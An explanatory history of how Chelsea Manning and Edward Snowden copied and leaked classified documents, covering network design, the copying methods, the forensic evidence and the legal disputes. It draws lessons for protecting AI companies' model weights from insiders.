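# The Manning and Snowden Leaks: Bulk Copying of Classified Documents by Insiders, and Its Lessons for Protecting AI Model Weights

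## What did Manning and Snowden leak, and how were the networks built?

Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden made two of the largest unauthorised disclosures of classified documents in US history. Manning, a junior US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent several hundred thousand military and diplomatic records to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave journalists tens of thousands of secret files in 2013. Both were insiders, people whose employer has given them access to its systems, data or buildings, so neither had to break in. Both carried out exfiltration, the moving of data out of a protected network without permission, on a scale that earlier leakers with photocopiers could not have matched.

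The cases now interest companies that build artificial intelligence. Much of an AI company's value is in its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model. Some employees can access the stored weights as part of their work, much as Manning and Snowden could access the documents.

### Chelsea Manning

Manning entered the Army in October 2007 and trained as an all-source intelligence analyst, a soldier who combines many kinds of reports into assessments for commanders. In October 2009 she deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq. In *United States v. Manning* (reproduced by FindLaw), the Army Court of Criminal Appeals called her an excellent analyst for her rank and experience. The court also noted that she had signed two nondisclosure agreements and had once prepared a slide show warning against putting sensitive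 information on the internet.

Most of what Manning sent to WikiLeaks came from four collections. Two were databases of "significant activity" reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, the short entries that units file after a bombing, a firefight or a casualty. The press called these databases the war logs. The third collection held State Department cables, the messages exchanged between embassies and Washington. The fourth held assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. She also sent other items, including a video from an American helicopter whose crew killed about a dozen people in Baghdad in 2007, two of them Reuters employees.

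- Late December 2009: Manning begins copying the war logs. Manning (2013), in *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, told the court that she first saved them as a backup for her section's work.
- January or early February 2010: on leave in Maryland, she uploads the war logs to WikiLeaks. The appeals court puts this in January; the dates in her own plea run to 3 February.
- February to May 2010: she sends the video, the Guantanamo assessments and the cables. WikiLeaks publishes the video on 5 April.
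- 25 May 2010: Adrian Lamo, a hacker to whom she had described the leak in online chats, reports her. The Army confines her within days.
- July 2010 to September 2011: WikiLeaks publishes the Afghan reports, the Iraq reports, the cables and the Guantanamo assessments, ending with the full set of cables without redactions.
- 28 February 2013: she pleads guilty to all or part of ten of the 22 counts, according to O'Brien's *Transcript*, a journalist's unofficial record of the hearing.
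- 30 July 2013: a military judge convicts her on 20 counts and, on 21 August, sentences her to 35 years.
- 17 January 2017: President Obama commutes the sentence to time served plus 120 days, and she leaves prison that May.
- 31 May 2018: the appeals court affirms the conviction, finding no First Amendment right to make the disclosures, as the Knight Institute's *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning* (2018) summarises the ruling. It affirmed the sentence too, The Washington Times (2018) reported.

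The commutation shortened Manning's imprisonment but did not overturn her convictions or her dishonorable discharge. Six of the 20 counts were under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law on national defence information. Another five were for theft of government property, one was for computer fraud, and eight were for military offences. The judge acquitted her of the most serious charge, knowingly giving intelligence to the enemy.

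The U.S. Army's *Charge Sheet* (2011) lists entire databases in its theft counts, but its espionage counts cover only small samples, with "more than twenty" records from each war database and "more than three" from Guantanamo. The computer fraud count for the main body of cables covers "more than seventy-five". Prosecutors therefore had to prove sensitivity for only a small number of documents, not the remaining hundreds of thousands, which matters for any later argument about harm.

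### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as a computer technician from 2006 to 2009 and then for the contractor Dell, mostly at NSA sites. In March 2012 he moved to Hawaii as a systems administrator. The job gave him privileged access, meaning rights that ordinary users lack, such as configuring machines and reading other people's files. Part of his work was moving large numbers of files between internal servers. A year later he joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst at the NSA's threat operations centre, which gave him access to still more documents.

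The fullest official chronology of the Snowden case is the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The review is hostile to Snowden, and committee staff did not interview him or his direct colleagues, to avoid interfering with a future prosecution. They relied on officials who had read reports of other people's interviews. The review is therefore less reliable on his motives than on dates and jobs, which the committee took largely from an NSA timeline.

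- 12 July 2012: by the committee's account, Snowden begins mass downloading without authorisation.
- December 2012 and January 2013: he contacts the journalist Glenn Greenwald, then the filmmaker Laura Poitras.
- Late March 2013: he starts at Booz Allen Hamilton.
- 19 May 2013: he flies to Hong Kong. Two days later he sends Poitras and the reporter Barton Gellman the keys to an encrypted archive.
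- 5 June 2013 (6 June in London): the *Guardian* publishes the first story, on a secret court order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. On 9 June he names himself as the source.
- 14 June 2013: federal prosecutors in Virginia charge him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act.
- 23 June 2013: he flies to Moscow. Russia grants him asylum on 1 August.
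- 26 September 2022: President Putin signs a decree making him a Russian citizen.

Snowden has never stood trial. In October 2026 he was living in Moscow, and his lawyer told the news agency TASS that his wife and children were applying for Russian citizenship too, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

The early stories dealt mainly with surveillance that affected ordinary people. Besides the phone records, they described PRISM, under which the NSA obtained communications from American internet companies, and "upstream" collection from the cables that carry internet traffic. Both programmes operate under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government target non-Americans outside the United States. Other files came from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. The committee maintains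 that the vast majority of what Snowden took had nothing to do with individual privacy and concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes.

### How many documents

SIPRNet is the US military's network for information classified up to Secret. NSANet is the NSA's internal network, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) is the Top Secret network that US intelligence agencies share.

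| Collection | Network | Documents copied | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq war logs | SIPRNet | more than 380,000 | U.S. Army charge sheet |
| Afghanistan war logs | SIPRNet | more than 90,000 | U.S. Army charge sheet |
| State Department cables | SIPRNet | more than 250,000 | U.S. Army charge sheet |
| Guantanamo assessments | SIPRNet | more than 700 | U.S. Army charge sheet |
| Snowden's files | NSANet and JWICS | about 1.5 million | House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence |

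Manning's four collections total about 720,000 records, consistent with the figure of more than 700,000 in MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014). Although a charge sheet is only an accusation, the judge convicted her on all five theft counts, four of which concern these collections. The appeals court, using the forensic evidence, also put the number of cables she downloaded at about 250,000.

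The figure of 1.5 million documents for Snowden is an official estimate of what he removed. Its basis is disputed, and it excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an Army message system. As far as anyone has shown, he handed over far fewer. The archive he unlocked for Poitras and Gellman held about 50,000 documents, and the *Guardian* put its own holding at around 58,000, according to *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026), a history on the site Libroot.org. Greenwald has since spoken of hundreds of thousands. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500 documents. The last documents to be published appeared in May 2019.

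A bulk leak is a disclosure of far more documents than the leaker has read or chosen individually. Manning's leak clearly was one. Snowden told the *Guardian* in June 2013 that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed, which is hard to believe of an archive of 50,000 files. However, he let journalists choose what to publish, and they published only a small fraction.

### Clearances, need-to-know and the air gap

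The United States classifies information at three levels according to the harm officials expect its release to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some intelligence is further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information, and a person needs separate approval to see it. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with material up to a given level. Manning held a clearance that covered compartmented intelligence. Snowden had held a Top Secret clearance since 2005, when he worked as a security guard at a University of Maryland research centre.

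Under the need-to-know rule, a person must have a clearance and also need the particular information for their work. With paper files, a custodian could apply the rule by asking why somebody wanted the folder. On a computer network, no custodian checks each request, so the rule is enforced only as far as somebody has built it into the system, through a password, a list of permitted users or a restriction on a particular database.

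The government separated its networks by classification level. Secret material travels on SIPRNet, and Top Secret intelligence on JWICS and NSANet. An "air gap" separates such networks from the public internet, so an outsider cannot simply connect. Inside each network the barriers were far lower. To get her SIPRNet account, Manning agreed to an acceptable use policy, promising to use the network for authorised purposes, protect classified information and add no unauthorised software. A user could break these promises without having to defeat any technical controls.

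Staff still need to move data on and off an air-gapped network to load software updates, pass files to allies and keep backups. They do this with removable media, such as discs, USB drives and memory cards. One safeguard is to restrict these transfers to data transfer agents, people authorised to move data on or off a classified system with removable media. In Manning's section, analysts burned discs themselves. She kept backups of the war logs on labelled rewritable discs, stored in the open, and carried the logs out on a disc.

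Manning and Snowden were two kinds of insider. Manning was an ordinary user of a network on which ordinary users could access a great deal of material. Snowden had administrator's rights for most of the period and could look in places his colleagues could not.

### Why so much was in one place

SIPRNet is older than the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacks changed what agencies were willing to put on networks like it. The national commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that different parts of the government had held separate pieces of information about the plot. The CIA knew in early 2000 that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, but officials did not put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001. The commission blamed, among other things, a Cold War assumption that the risk of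 disclosure always outweighed the benefit of wider sharing, and it called for incentives to share. Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which ordered the president to create an "information sharing environment" for terrorism intelligence across agencies. People in government described the change as a move from "need to know" to "need to share".

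The State Department made its cables available to other agencies over SIPRNet through a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. An embassy official who wanted a cable to go there gave it the tag SIPDIS. In O'Brien's *Transcript* of a June 2012 hearing, Marguerite Coffey, who had led the department's review of its information security after the leak, confirmed that the tag marked cables for sharing outside the department. She said she was not aware of any password or similar requirement for reaching the database from SIPRNet. A diplomat who tagged a cable was therefore sharing it with everyone who had a SIPRNet account.

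Manning had routine access to the war reports. US Central Command, which ran both wars, kept them in twin databases, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan, which thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used. Manning described her access to both as "unlimited". She had read about Afghanistan at her base in New York because the Army planned to send her brigade there, and she had loaded Afghan reports into an incident tracker before the Army changed the destination to Baghdad. She kept her access to the Afghan reports after the change. She said the Army expected an all-source analyst to look "anywhere and everywhere" for information.

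The first cable Manning leaked, titled "Reykjavik-13", concerned a diplomatic dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands. She searched for it because people in a WikiLeaks chat room had taken an interest in the dispute. Her work in eastern Baghdad did not require it, but the database had no way to distinguish searches made for work from those made out of curiosity.

Snowden also benefited from the pooling of information across agencies. The House committee found that he downloaded classified web pages belonging to other intelligence agencies as well as the NSA's own.

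Sharing documents helps analysts connect facts that would mean little apart, but it also increases how much one insider can take. Suppose that *N* people can each reach *M* documents, and that each person has the same small chance *p* of copying all of them. The expected loss is then *N* × *p* × *M* documents. If twice as many people get access, the expected loss doubles, and if each person can also reach twice as many documents, it quadruples, even though *p* has not changed. The benefit does not grow in the same fixed proportion, because most pairs of documents are unrelated and an analyst has time to read only a few documents.

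Agencies still need to share classified documents. The harm from sharing too little was clear in 2001, and it falls on people who never learn which document would have helped them. But permission to read the ten cables relevant to a task is different from permission to copy a quarter of a million, and SIPRNet in effect granted both together. The State Department's first remedy was blunt. Before the end of November 2010, it had withdrawn the database from SIPRNet and left it only on JWICS, so soldiers and officials without a Top Secret account lost access to all the cables, including any they had good reason to read.

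## How did Manning copy the records in Iraq?

Manning copied the records at her own desk during ordinary shifts, burned them onto rewritable CDs and carried the CDs out of the building. She used her own account and added only free programs from the internet. The fullest account is the batch-by-batch statement she read to the court in February 2013 in support of her partial guilty plea. Army investigators and several of her colleagues testified about the same events at a pretrial hearing in December 2011 and again at the trial in June 2013. Her dates and theirs mostly agree to within a day or two, but she had heard much of the investigators' evidence before she made the statement, which weakens the confirmation. Still, she had little reason to lie about how she copied the records, since the details only made her easier to convict.

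### The room and its machines

The brigade's intelligence section at Forward Operating Base Hammer worked in a temporary Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a room set aside for classified work. Its computers connected to SIPRNet and, separately, to the military's unclassified network. For most of the deployment, Manning worked nights, from 10 p.m. to 10 a.m. She shared two SIPRNet laptops, an Alienware and a Dell, with a day-shift analyst, Chad Madaras.

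The civilian engineer who maintained the laptops testified that at least one needed attention every day, most often because of heat and dust, according to O'Brien's transcript of the hearing on 18 December 2011. The machine that Manning and Madaras shared seemed to need the most attention. A repair could mean wiping the laptop, which erased any work that analysts had saved only there. Manning said she therefore kept backups as paper printouts, on both laptops, on a drive that the whole brigade shared over SIPRNet, and, for the largest sets of data, on CDs. Madaras confirmed at the trial that the section expected analysts to save files to CDs or the shared drive, as Nathan Fuller of Manning's support network reported in CounterPunch.

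Captain Casey Fulton, an intelligence officer in the section, said that analysts also had to burn CDs to share information with the Iraqis, and that soldiers were not allowed to burn them for anything else. The USB ports on both laptops were disabled, so a thumb drive would not have worked, but both laptops had Roxio, a disc-burning program. The brigade relied on trust to keep soldiers from burning classified files to a CD. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who ran the brigade's networks, told the hearing that no technical restriction prevented it.

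A soldier carrying a CD did not stand out, because soldiers listened to music, watched films and played games on the SIPRNet computers they used for analysis. They bought some of this material in Iraqi street markets, according to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*, and much of it ended up on the shared drive. Cherepko deleted the music when he found it, but it kept reappearing, and nobody faced punishment for it.

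The rules on software were about as loose in practice. Only the engineer had administrator rights on the analysis laptops, and requests for new programs went through him to his civilian bosses, which took a couple of days. But soldiers could put a program on the desktop and run it without special rights. Many did so with mIRC, a chat program that the brigade used to talk to its division and to aviation units. Under questioning, the engineer agreed that the laptops could have had settings to block this but didn't.

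In March 2011 a general sent Cherepko a letter of admonishment for failing to ensure that the brigade's network was properly certified under the Defense Department's process for checking information systems against security requirements. Cherepko said he had no training in the process and had never submitted the paperwork, but he believed that somebody had inspected the secure room itself. He also could not find the acceptable use policy that Manning was supposed to have signed. The brigade kept the forms of more than 2,000 users on paper and had misplaced some of them, including Cherepko's.

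### The war logs

Manning at first saved only the reports from in and around her brigade's area, but later decided it would be simpler to save all of them. She exported the Iraq table and then the Afghanistan table, a month of reports at a time, while she did other work. Each table took about a week. She compressed the files with WinRAR, which she had downloaded on the unclassified network and moved to SIPRNet on a CD. Because the reports were text, which compresses well, nearly half a million fitted on one rewritable disc. The labelled disc stayed in the section's conference room, where any analyst could use it when SIPRNet was down.

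On 8 January 2010 she put that disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform, finished her shift and went to her living quarters, where she copied the files to her own laptop. She put the disc back at the start of her next shift, so nobody would have noticed it was missing. Before going on leave she moved the files to her camera's memory card. On 3 February, after failing to interest two newspapers, she uploaded them from her aunt's house in Maryland through WikiLeaks' online submission form. She used Tor, a network that hides where an internet connection comes from. She left the memory card in a camera case at the house.

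Manning said that she had no other use in mind when she made the backup and decided to release the reports later, but her search history raises some doubt about this. Intelink, the search engine for SIPRNet, logged the searches made from each computer. O'Brien's *Witness* (2011), a summary of the evidence of the Army's lead forensic examiner, David Shaver, records more than 100 searches for "WikiLeaks" from one of her two laptops. The first was on 1 December 2009, several weeks before the exports began. Another examiner found that a file on her external drive, created on 30 November, contained contact details for WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange.

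The Army appeals court concluded that Manning had searched government databases for material that WikiLeaks was asking for. But the logs of her searches ran to hundreds of pages, and prosecutors accepted at the trial that only three of those searches matched entries on WikiLeaks' list of most wanted documents, according to O'Brien's *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013*. Manning may well have been backing up her work and taking an interest in WikiLeaks at the same time. Anyone watching the network in early January would have seen an analyst exporting the kind of report she used every day, and would have had no reason for suspicion without knowing about the searches.

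### One cable and a video

Manning learned of the State Department's database from her superiors. She said that in late December 2009 an officer emailed every analyst in her section a link to it and told them to read the cables and use them in their work. O'Brien's summary dates the email to January and names the sender as Captain Steven Lim, acting on orders from headquarters. Manning read almost every cable about Iraq, then others that interested her.

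Manning found the Iceland cable on 14 February, burned it to a CD the next day and uploaded it from her quarters. WikiLeaks published it within hours. Until then she had heard nothing about the war logs she had sent earlier, and she took the quick publication as proof that the submission form worked and that WikiLeaks had received the logs too.

The same day, Manning copied the video of the 2007 helicopter attack and the rules of engagement onto a disc. The video was on the brigade's shared drive, and other analysts had been watching it and arguing about whether the crew had broken the rules. She first meant to give both to Reuters in London after her deployment, but the response to the Iceland cable changed her mind, and she uploaded them to WikiLeaks on about 21 February.

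Manning's account of a second copy of the video is one of the closer matches to the physical evidence. She said that in late April she burned another disc for Reuters, put a classification sticker on it to make it look authentic and stored it in a case with her Arabic language CDs. Investigators found a disc with a SECRET sticker in such a case in her quarters, and the video on it appeared to date from 27 April.

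### Automating the downloads

Manning used wget, a free program that downloads files from web servers, to copy the next two collections. The user supplies a list of addresses, and wget fetches the files one after another without further clicks. It runs in the background while the user does other work. The State Department's portal, though, was designed for people to find and open each cable individually.

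On 7 March she asked a contact at WikiLeaks whether the Guantanamo assessments would be useful to anyone. He thought they would add to the historical record and might help detainees' lawyers. She used wget to download them from the list of links the same day, burned them to a CD and uploaded them on 8 March. She also sent a 2008 Army counterintelligence report that described WikiLeaks as a security threat.

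The cables took longer. She ran several copies of wget at once from 28 March to 9 April, downloading an average of roughly 19,000 cables a day. On 10 April she carried them out on a CD, sorted and compressed them on her own laptop, and uploaded them. By then she was sending files directly to a folder on a WikiLeaks server instead of using the public form.

The table gives the main batches with the dates in her statement.

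| Material | Copied or burned to disc | How she obtained it | Sent to WikiLeaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| War logs | Late December to early January | Monthly exports from the two databases | 3 February |
| Iceland cable | 15 February | Single download | 15 February |
| Helicopter video and rules of engagement | 15 February | Brigade's shared drive and searches | About 21 February |
| Papers on 15 people detained by Iraqi police | 4 March | Her own assignment | 5 March |
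| Guantanamo assessments | 7 March | wget | 8 March |
| Two documents from an unnamed government body | 22 March | Ordinary browsing | Undated |
| State Department cables | 28 March to 9 April | wget | On or after 10 April |
| Files on a 2009 airstrike in Afghanistan | Undated, after a late March search | Ordinary download | Same day or the next |

WikiLeaks did not publish the papers on the detainees. On 3 May Manning downloaded the cables from March and April as an update, but the file became corrupted in transfer. She meant to make another copy but never did, because the section removed her from the secure room on 8 May after an altercation with another soldier.

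Manning kept copying after her removal. The Army moved her to a supply office, where one of the computers she used was also connected to SIPRNet. On 7 May, WikiLeaks asked the public for military email addresses. On about 13 May, she downloaded some 74,000 of them from the unclassified network, rather than SIPRNet, and moved them to her own laptop. The appeals court noted that nobody had produced evidence that she sent them on.

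### How the Army found her

No network alarm led to Manning. After the Iceland cable appeared in February, the State Department opened an inquiry into how it had leaked. After the helicopter video appeared in April, Manning told Captain Fulton that it looked like the one on the section's shared drive. Fulton replied that it could not be the same video, so Manning emailed Fulton links to compare the two. In December 2011, Fulton told the hearing that she still did not know whether they matched.

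On 20 May 2010 Manning began an encrypted chat with the hacker Adrian Lamo. Using the name "bradass87", she told him about the material she had sent and how she had moved it across the air gap. He reported her five days later, 111 days after she uploaded the war logs. Special Agent Mark Mander, who led the Army's investigation, testified that it started with an email about a possible unauthorised disclosure by a military intelligence analyst.

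Throughout this time, Intelink logged Manning's searches, a network sensor recorded how much data her laptops received, and the State Department's firewall recorded the number of connections. Investigators collected these logs only after they knew whose computers to examine. If Manning had not confided in Lamo, she might have leaked the update to the cables as well as the first batch, and the evidence does not show how much longer she could have continued.

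### What the investigators recovered

The first examiner, Special Agent Calder Robertson, worked in Baghdad because travel to Hammer was too dangerous. Colleagues brought him three computers from the secure room, two from the supply office, Manning's Apple laptop, her external drive and the disc with the SECRET sticker. In the *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), the version of his evidence that both sides accepted, he described copying each item bit for bit. He checked each copy with a hash, a value computed from the entire contents that changes if even a single space changes. Examiners then worked only on the copies.

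The Alienware laptop contained traces of wget, first used on 7 March, and a spreadsheet called "backup.xls". One sheet listed about 10,000 cable numbers, each with the typed command that would download that cable. Another contained the number 251,288, one more than the number of cables WikiLeaks published, which would make sense if Manning was preparing an update to follow the first batch. The Dell held more than 100,000 complete cables in deleted space, the part of a drive where the remains of erased files stay until new data overwrites them.

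The network records match these dates. According to O'Brien's transcript of the hearing on 19 December 2011, Shaver presented daily totals for data passing between Manning's two laptops and the State Department's server. The total from 28 March to 1 April was about 9.8 gigabytes, with a peak of 2.7 gigabytes on 30 March. The Guantanamo server's busiest day was 7 March. The State Department's firewall logged roughly 800,000 connections between March and May.

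The evidence that anything had left the building came from the names of the discs. Roxio names each disc after the date and time it was burned, so "100527_0357" means 3.57 am on 27 May 2010. Manning's Apple laptop had kept the names of discs she inserted. Mark Johnson, a contractor who examined the laptop, matched those names to discs burned on the SIPRNet computers, the earliest on 15 February and the last on 4 May. The same discs had therefore been in computers on both sides of the air gap.

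The laptop also held the remains of about 16,000 cables, a small program for turning the cables' web pages into a table, and a WikiLeaks page with the words "Upload Complete". Johnson recovered 14 to 16 pages of chats with an account that Manning had first listed as Nathaniel Frank and later as Julian Assange. Manning had encrypted the chats, but according to eWeek, her chat program saved readable logs by default.

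The laptop was less useful for tracing the war logs, because Manning had erased its drive on 25 January. On 31 January she started erasing the drive's empty space as well, but the process did not finish. Investigators relied on the memory card from her aunt's house. It held an encrypted archive, created on the evening of 30 January, that contained both sets of war logs and opened with her laptop password. Shaver compared the logs line by line with the reports on WikiLeaks' site and concluded that the card's files appeared to be the source.

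The defence found gaps in this evidence. Two analysts shared each laptop, and Shaver did not know whether they also shared passwords. He could not date the cables in the Dell's deleted space or link them to a user. He had not examined the other computers in the room, which the Army later destroyed. The State Department's web server had no logs from before 3 May, and Shaver could not trace how the memory card had reached investigators. He conceded that an archive of about 10,000 cables on the Alienware matched nothing WikiLeaks had published.

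Madaras testified that he had never heard of wget, opened the State Department's database or used Manning's account, which closed part of the first gap. Manning's statement later dealt with most of the rest. She confirmed that she had used the memory card and left it at her aunt's house. The unpublished cables are probably the May update, which never reached WikiLeaks.

### Was wget forbidden?

By the trial, Manning had admitted taking and sending most of the material, and the main technical dispute left was over wget. Prosecutors said that she had broken Army regulations by putting it on a classified computer, and that using it to fetch cables was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

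On the regulations, the defence could point to how the section worked in practice. Shaver agreed at the trial that wget was not a hacking tool and did not need administrator's rights. It lacked the Army's certificate of networthiness, its approval for use on military networks, but he said that this did not amount to a ban. Neither he nor Madaras knew of a specific rule against running a program from the desktop, and mIRC had spread through the section in much the same way. The written rules were stricter. The appeals court, in the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, cited the acceptable use policy and an Army regulation against unapproved free software. The trial judge, Colonel Denise Lind, relied on four witnesses who said that wget was unauthorised, and she convicted Manning on the regulation counts. This seems right under the written rules, though the Army had done little to make its own analysts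 take them seriously.

The hacking count depended on what the statute meant by obtaining information in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Prosecutors first argued that Manning had exceeded her access by using it for an improper purpose. Lind rejected this before the trial, ruling that the phrase covered restrictions on access, not on what a person does with information afterwards. The *Manning Filed Brief*, her lawyers' 2016 appeal, describes the prosecution's next theory, which was that her method broke the law because wget bypassed the normal portal and downloaded cables quickly. Lind accepted that a restriction on access could include the manner of access, and convicted her. The count carried up to ten more years in prison.

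Her lawyers replied that she had permission to read every one of the cables, so the tool she used to fetch them made no difference. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the appeal, arguing that Congress had written the law against people who break into computers and that breaking an employer's written policy on software should not be a federal crime. The appeals court disagreed, saying that wget had let Manning go around the portal and contact the server directly, and that clicking through the portal seventy-five times would have presented "a different issue".

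The defence had the stronger argument. The portal required no password, so bypassing it gave Manning access only to records she was already allowed to open. Bypassing it also let her copy them fast enough to make the leak possible, but the statute does not mention speed. In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The court left open whether a written policy alone can put something off limits, so the ruling does not settle Manning's case, but it makes the theory behind her conviction harder to defend.

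### What remains uncertain

The best-known detail of the leak, that Manning disguised her discs as music CDs, is also one of the least certain. She told Lamo that she would bring in a CD labelled with something like "Lady Gaga", erase the music and write the files in its place. Lamo had asked whether that was how she got the cables out, and she had answered "perhaps". Her court statement does not mention a music disc, and in it she described an openly labelled backup of the war logs. She may have disguised the later discs, but nobody appears to have found one, and the investigators' matching of disc names does not depend on whether she did.

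The appeals court's account differs from Manning's in several places. The court puts the war-log upload in January, which is less plausible than her date of 3 February because the archive on the memory card dates only from the evening of 30 January. The court says she first installed wget in late March, but Shaver found it in use on 7 March. It also suggests that file corruption stopped her from uploading all the cables. This fits the May update but is hard to reconcile with the quarter of a million cables that WikiLeaks published. None of these differences affects the convictions.

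The court also found that in March she asked Assange for help getting around SIPRNet's security to browse it anonymously. In her statement, she left this out and said that nobody at WikiLeaks pressed her for material and that the decisions were hers. The finding and her statement could both be true, but the request suggests that she knew her user account left a trail and wanted to avoid it.

Manning and the prosecutors disagreed about when she copied the airstrike files. Manning said that she came across them in late March 2010, and the military's server logs show her laptop downloading a presentation from the folder on 10 April. But WikiLeaks had announced on 8 January that it held encrypted video of American bomb strikes on civilians. Prosecutors produced a video of the same strike from a computer at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where somebody had saved it on 15 December 2009 and tried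 to break its password. If Manning had been the source of that copy, she would have begun leaking before she exported the war logs, which would have discredited her account of an innocent backup. Shaver conceded under cross-examination that the Brookhaven video was not the one from her workstation.

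## How did Snowden collect documents at NSA Hawaii?

Snowden collected documents in Hawaii from the summer of 2012 until May 2013, and much of the copying resembled his ordinary work. He downloaded internal web pages in bulk with tools the agency provided for administrators. He searched colleagues' files with his administrator's rights and, according to the NSA, used at least one colleague's login. He then copied the files off the network using a type of desktop computer that had a weakness nobody at the agency seems to have noticed.

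Snowden has described his methods only in a memoir and in interviews, whereas Manning described hers in court, where prosecutors could compare her statement with the data on her computers. The main official source is again the review by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. The committee filed a declassified version on 23 December 2016, with key paragraphs blacked out.

### What the official account rests on

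Committee staff spent two years on the review. They requested hundreds of documents, attended dozens of briefings and visited both of Snowden's workplaces in Hawaii. They did not question Snowden, his supervisors or his co-workers.

According to the footnotes in its report, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence relied mostly on an October 2014 NSA paper for the technical steps. The paper was a reconstruction of Snowden's methods from forensic traces. The committee's account of what his colleagues saw and heard came from an NSA attorney and a security official, whom staff interviewed in January 2016. A 2012 conversation between two administrators therefore reached the committee third-hand, more than three years later. The forensic reconstruction deserves more trust, but it is the NSA's account of its own failure, and nobody outside the government can check it.

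Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received files from Snowden, criticized the review as one-sided in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* (September 2016). Only a short summary was public at the time, so his criticism does not cover the detailed account of the downloads. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who covers surveillance, went through the declassified text page by page in emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016). She noted, for example, that the story that Snowden attended a hackers' conference in China came from a co-worker who did not much like him.

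The House Intelligence Committee's hostility also shows in what it chose to emphasize. Its list of highlights quoted the passages about Snowden searching colleagues' drives and finding the answers to an employment test, but left out those about the computer loophole and the lack of any network alert.

### Copying the internal web

Snowden worked in the "tunnel" at Kunia, an underground building dating from the Second World War. Most of the NSA's Hawaii staff had moved to a new building at the start of 2012, but the technical support workers stayed behind. He moved files between internal servers that ran Microsoft SharePoint, a program for storing and sharing documents through web pages.

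The committee dates the start of Snowden's unauthorised mass downloading to 12 July 2012. He used wget, which Manning had used two years earlier, and DownThemAll, a browser add-on that also downloads files in bulk. Manning had brought wget onto her network herself, but at the NSA both tools were already available to administrators, who needed to fetch large numbers of files over slow or unreliable connections.

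Snowden sometimes wrote short scripts to produce the lists of web addresses that these tools need. If an internal site numbered its pages 1, 2, 3 and so on, a script could list every address and the tool would download all the pages. According to the committee, he downloaded everything he could, without singling out subjects that affected privacy.

Snowden does not deny writing such tools, but he explains his use of them differently. His fullest account is in his memoir, *Permanent Record*, which Electrospaces' *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019) quotes at length and mostly criticises. He writes that he began by reading "readboards", internal bulletin boards where NSA sites posted news, and saving whatever interested him. After a complaint that he had exceeded his storage quota, he decided to share the collection with his colleagues, which gave him "the perfect cover" for gathering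 more.

Snowden says his boss then approved an automated version called Heartbeat, which searched for new documents on NSANet, JWICS and the networks of the CIA and the FBI. It copied whole documents so that Hawaii would still have them if the cable to headquarters failed. He says nearly everything he later gave to journalists came through Heartbeat.

The committee may be describing the same activity, but Heartbeat does not appear in the declassified text, and redactions follow the description of the downloading tools. It is therefore unclear whether the NSA thinks Snowden exploited an approved project or worked outside one. If his boss approved Heartbeat, copying whole documents in bulk was part of his job, and his clearest breach was taking them away.

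The committee comes close to accepting this in a footnote. It acknowledges that Snowden had authority to move large amounts of data around the network, but not to take data off the network to disclose it. But even by his own account, he was using the project as cover, so his boss would have approved it without knowing one of its purposes.

### Searching colleagues' files

Snowden next used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives, the storage space each person has on a central server. He copied whatever interested him. The number of people affected is blacked out in the committee's report.

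Snowden's searches soon went beyond surveillance. Some of the drives he searched belonged to people who were deciding whether to hire him, and he looked for personnel files and papers about hiring and promotion. In September 2012 he took a test for Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. The committee says he passed after finding the test and its answers among the documents he had already taken. The unit offered him a job at about $70,000 a year, but he turned it down because he thought he should get a grade paying nearly $120,000.

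The committee's source on the test answers was a *Vanity Fair* article quoting the NSA's deputy director, Rick Ledgett, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the account of the hiring files is right, those searches are the hardest part of Snowden's conduct to explain as an inquiry into surveillance. Electrospaces found no answer to the accusation in his memoir.

Snowden's legitimate work could also expose him to restricted material. In an October 2019 podcast he described helping another team run "dirty word searches", which look for terms that should not appear on a system of a given classification. One search turned up a draft report on STELLARWIND, the warrantless surveillance programme that President Bush authorised after the 11 September 2001 attacks. An employee of the NSA's inspector general had left it on a system that was not secure enough for it. Snowden was supposed to delete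 the draft, but he read all of it first.

### The dispute over passwords

The most serious disagreement about Snowden's methods concerns his colleagues' credentials. In November 2013 Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 fellow workers in Hawaii to give him their logins and passwords by saying he needed them for his job. A second source told Reuters that "a handful" of colleagues had lost their assignments over it, according to ABA Journal's *Reuters: Snowden accessed some classified US info*.

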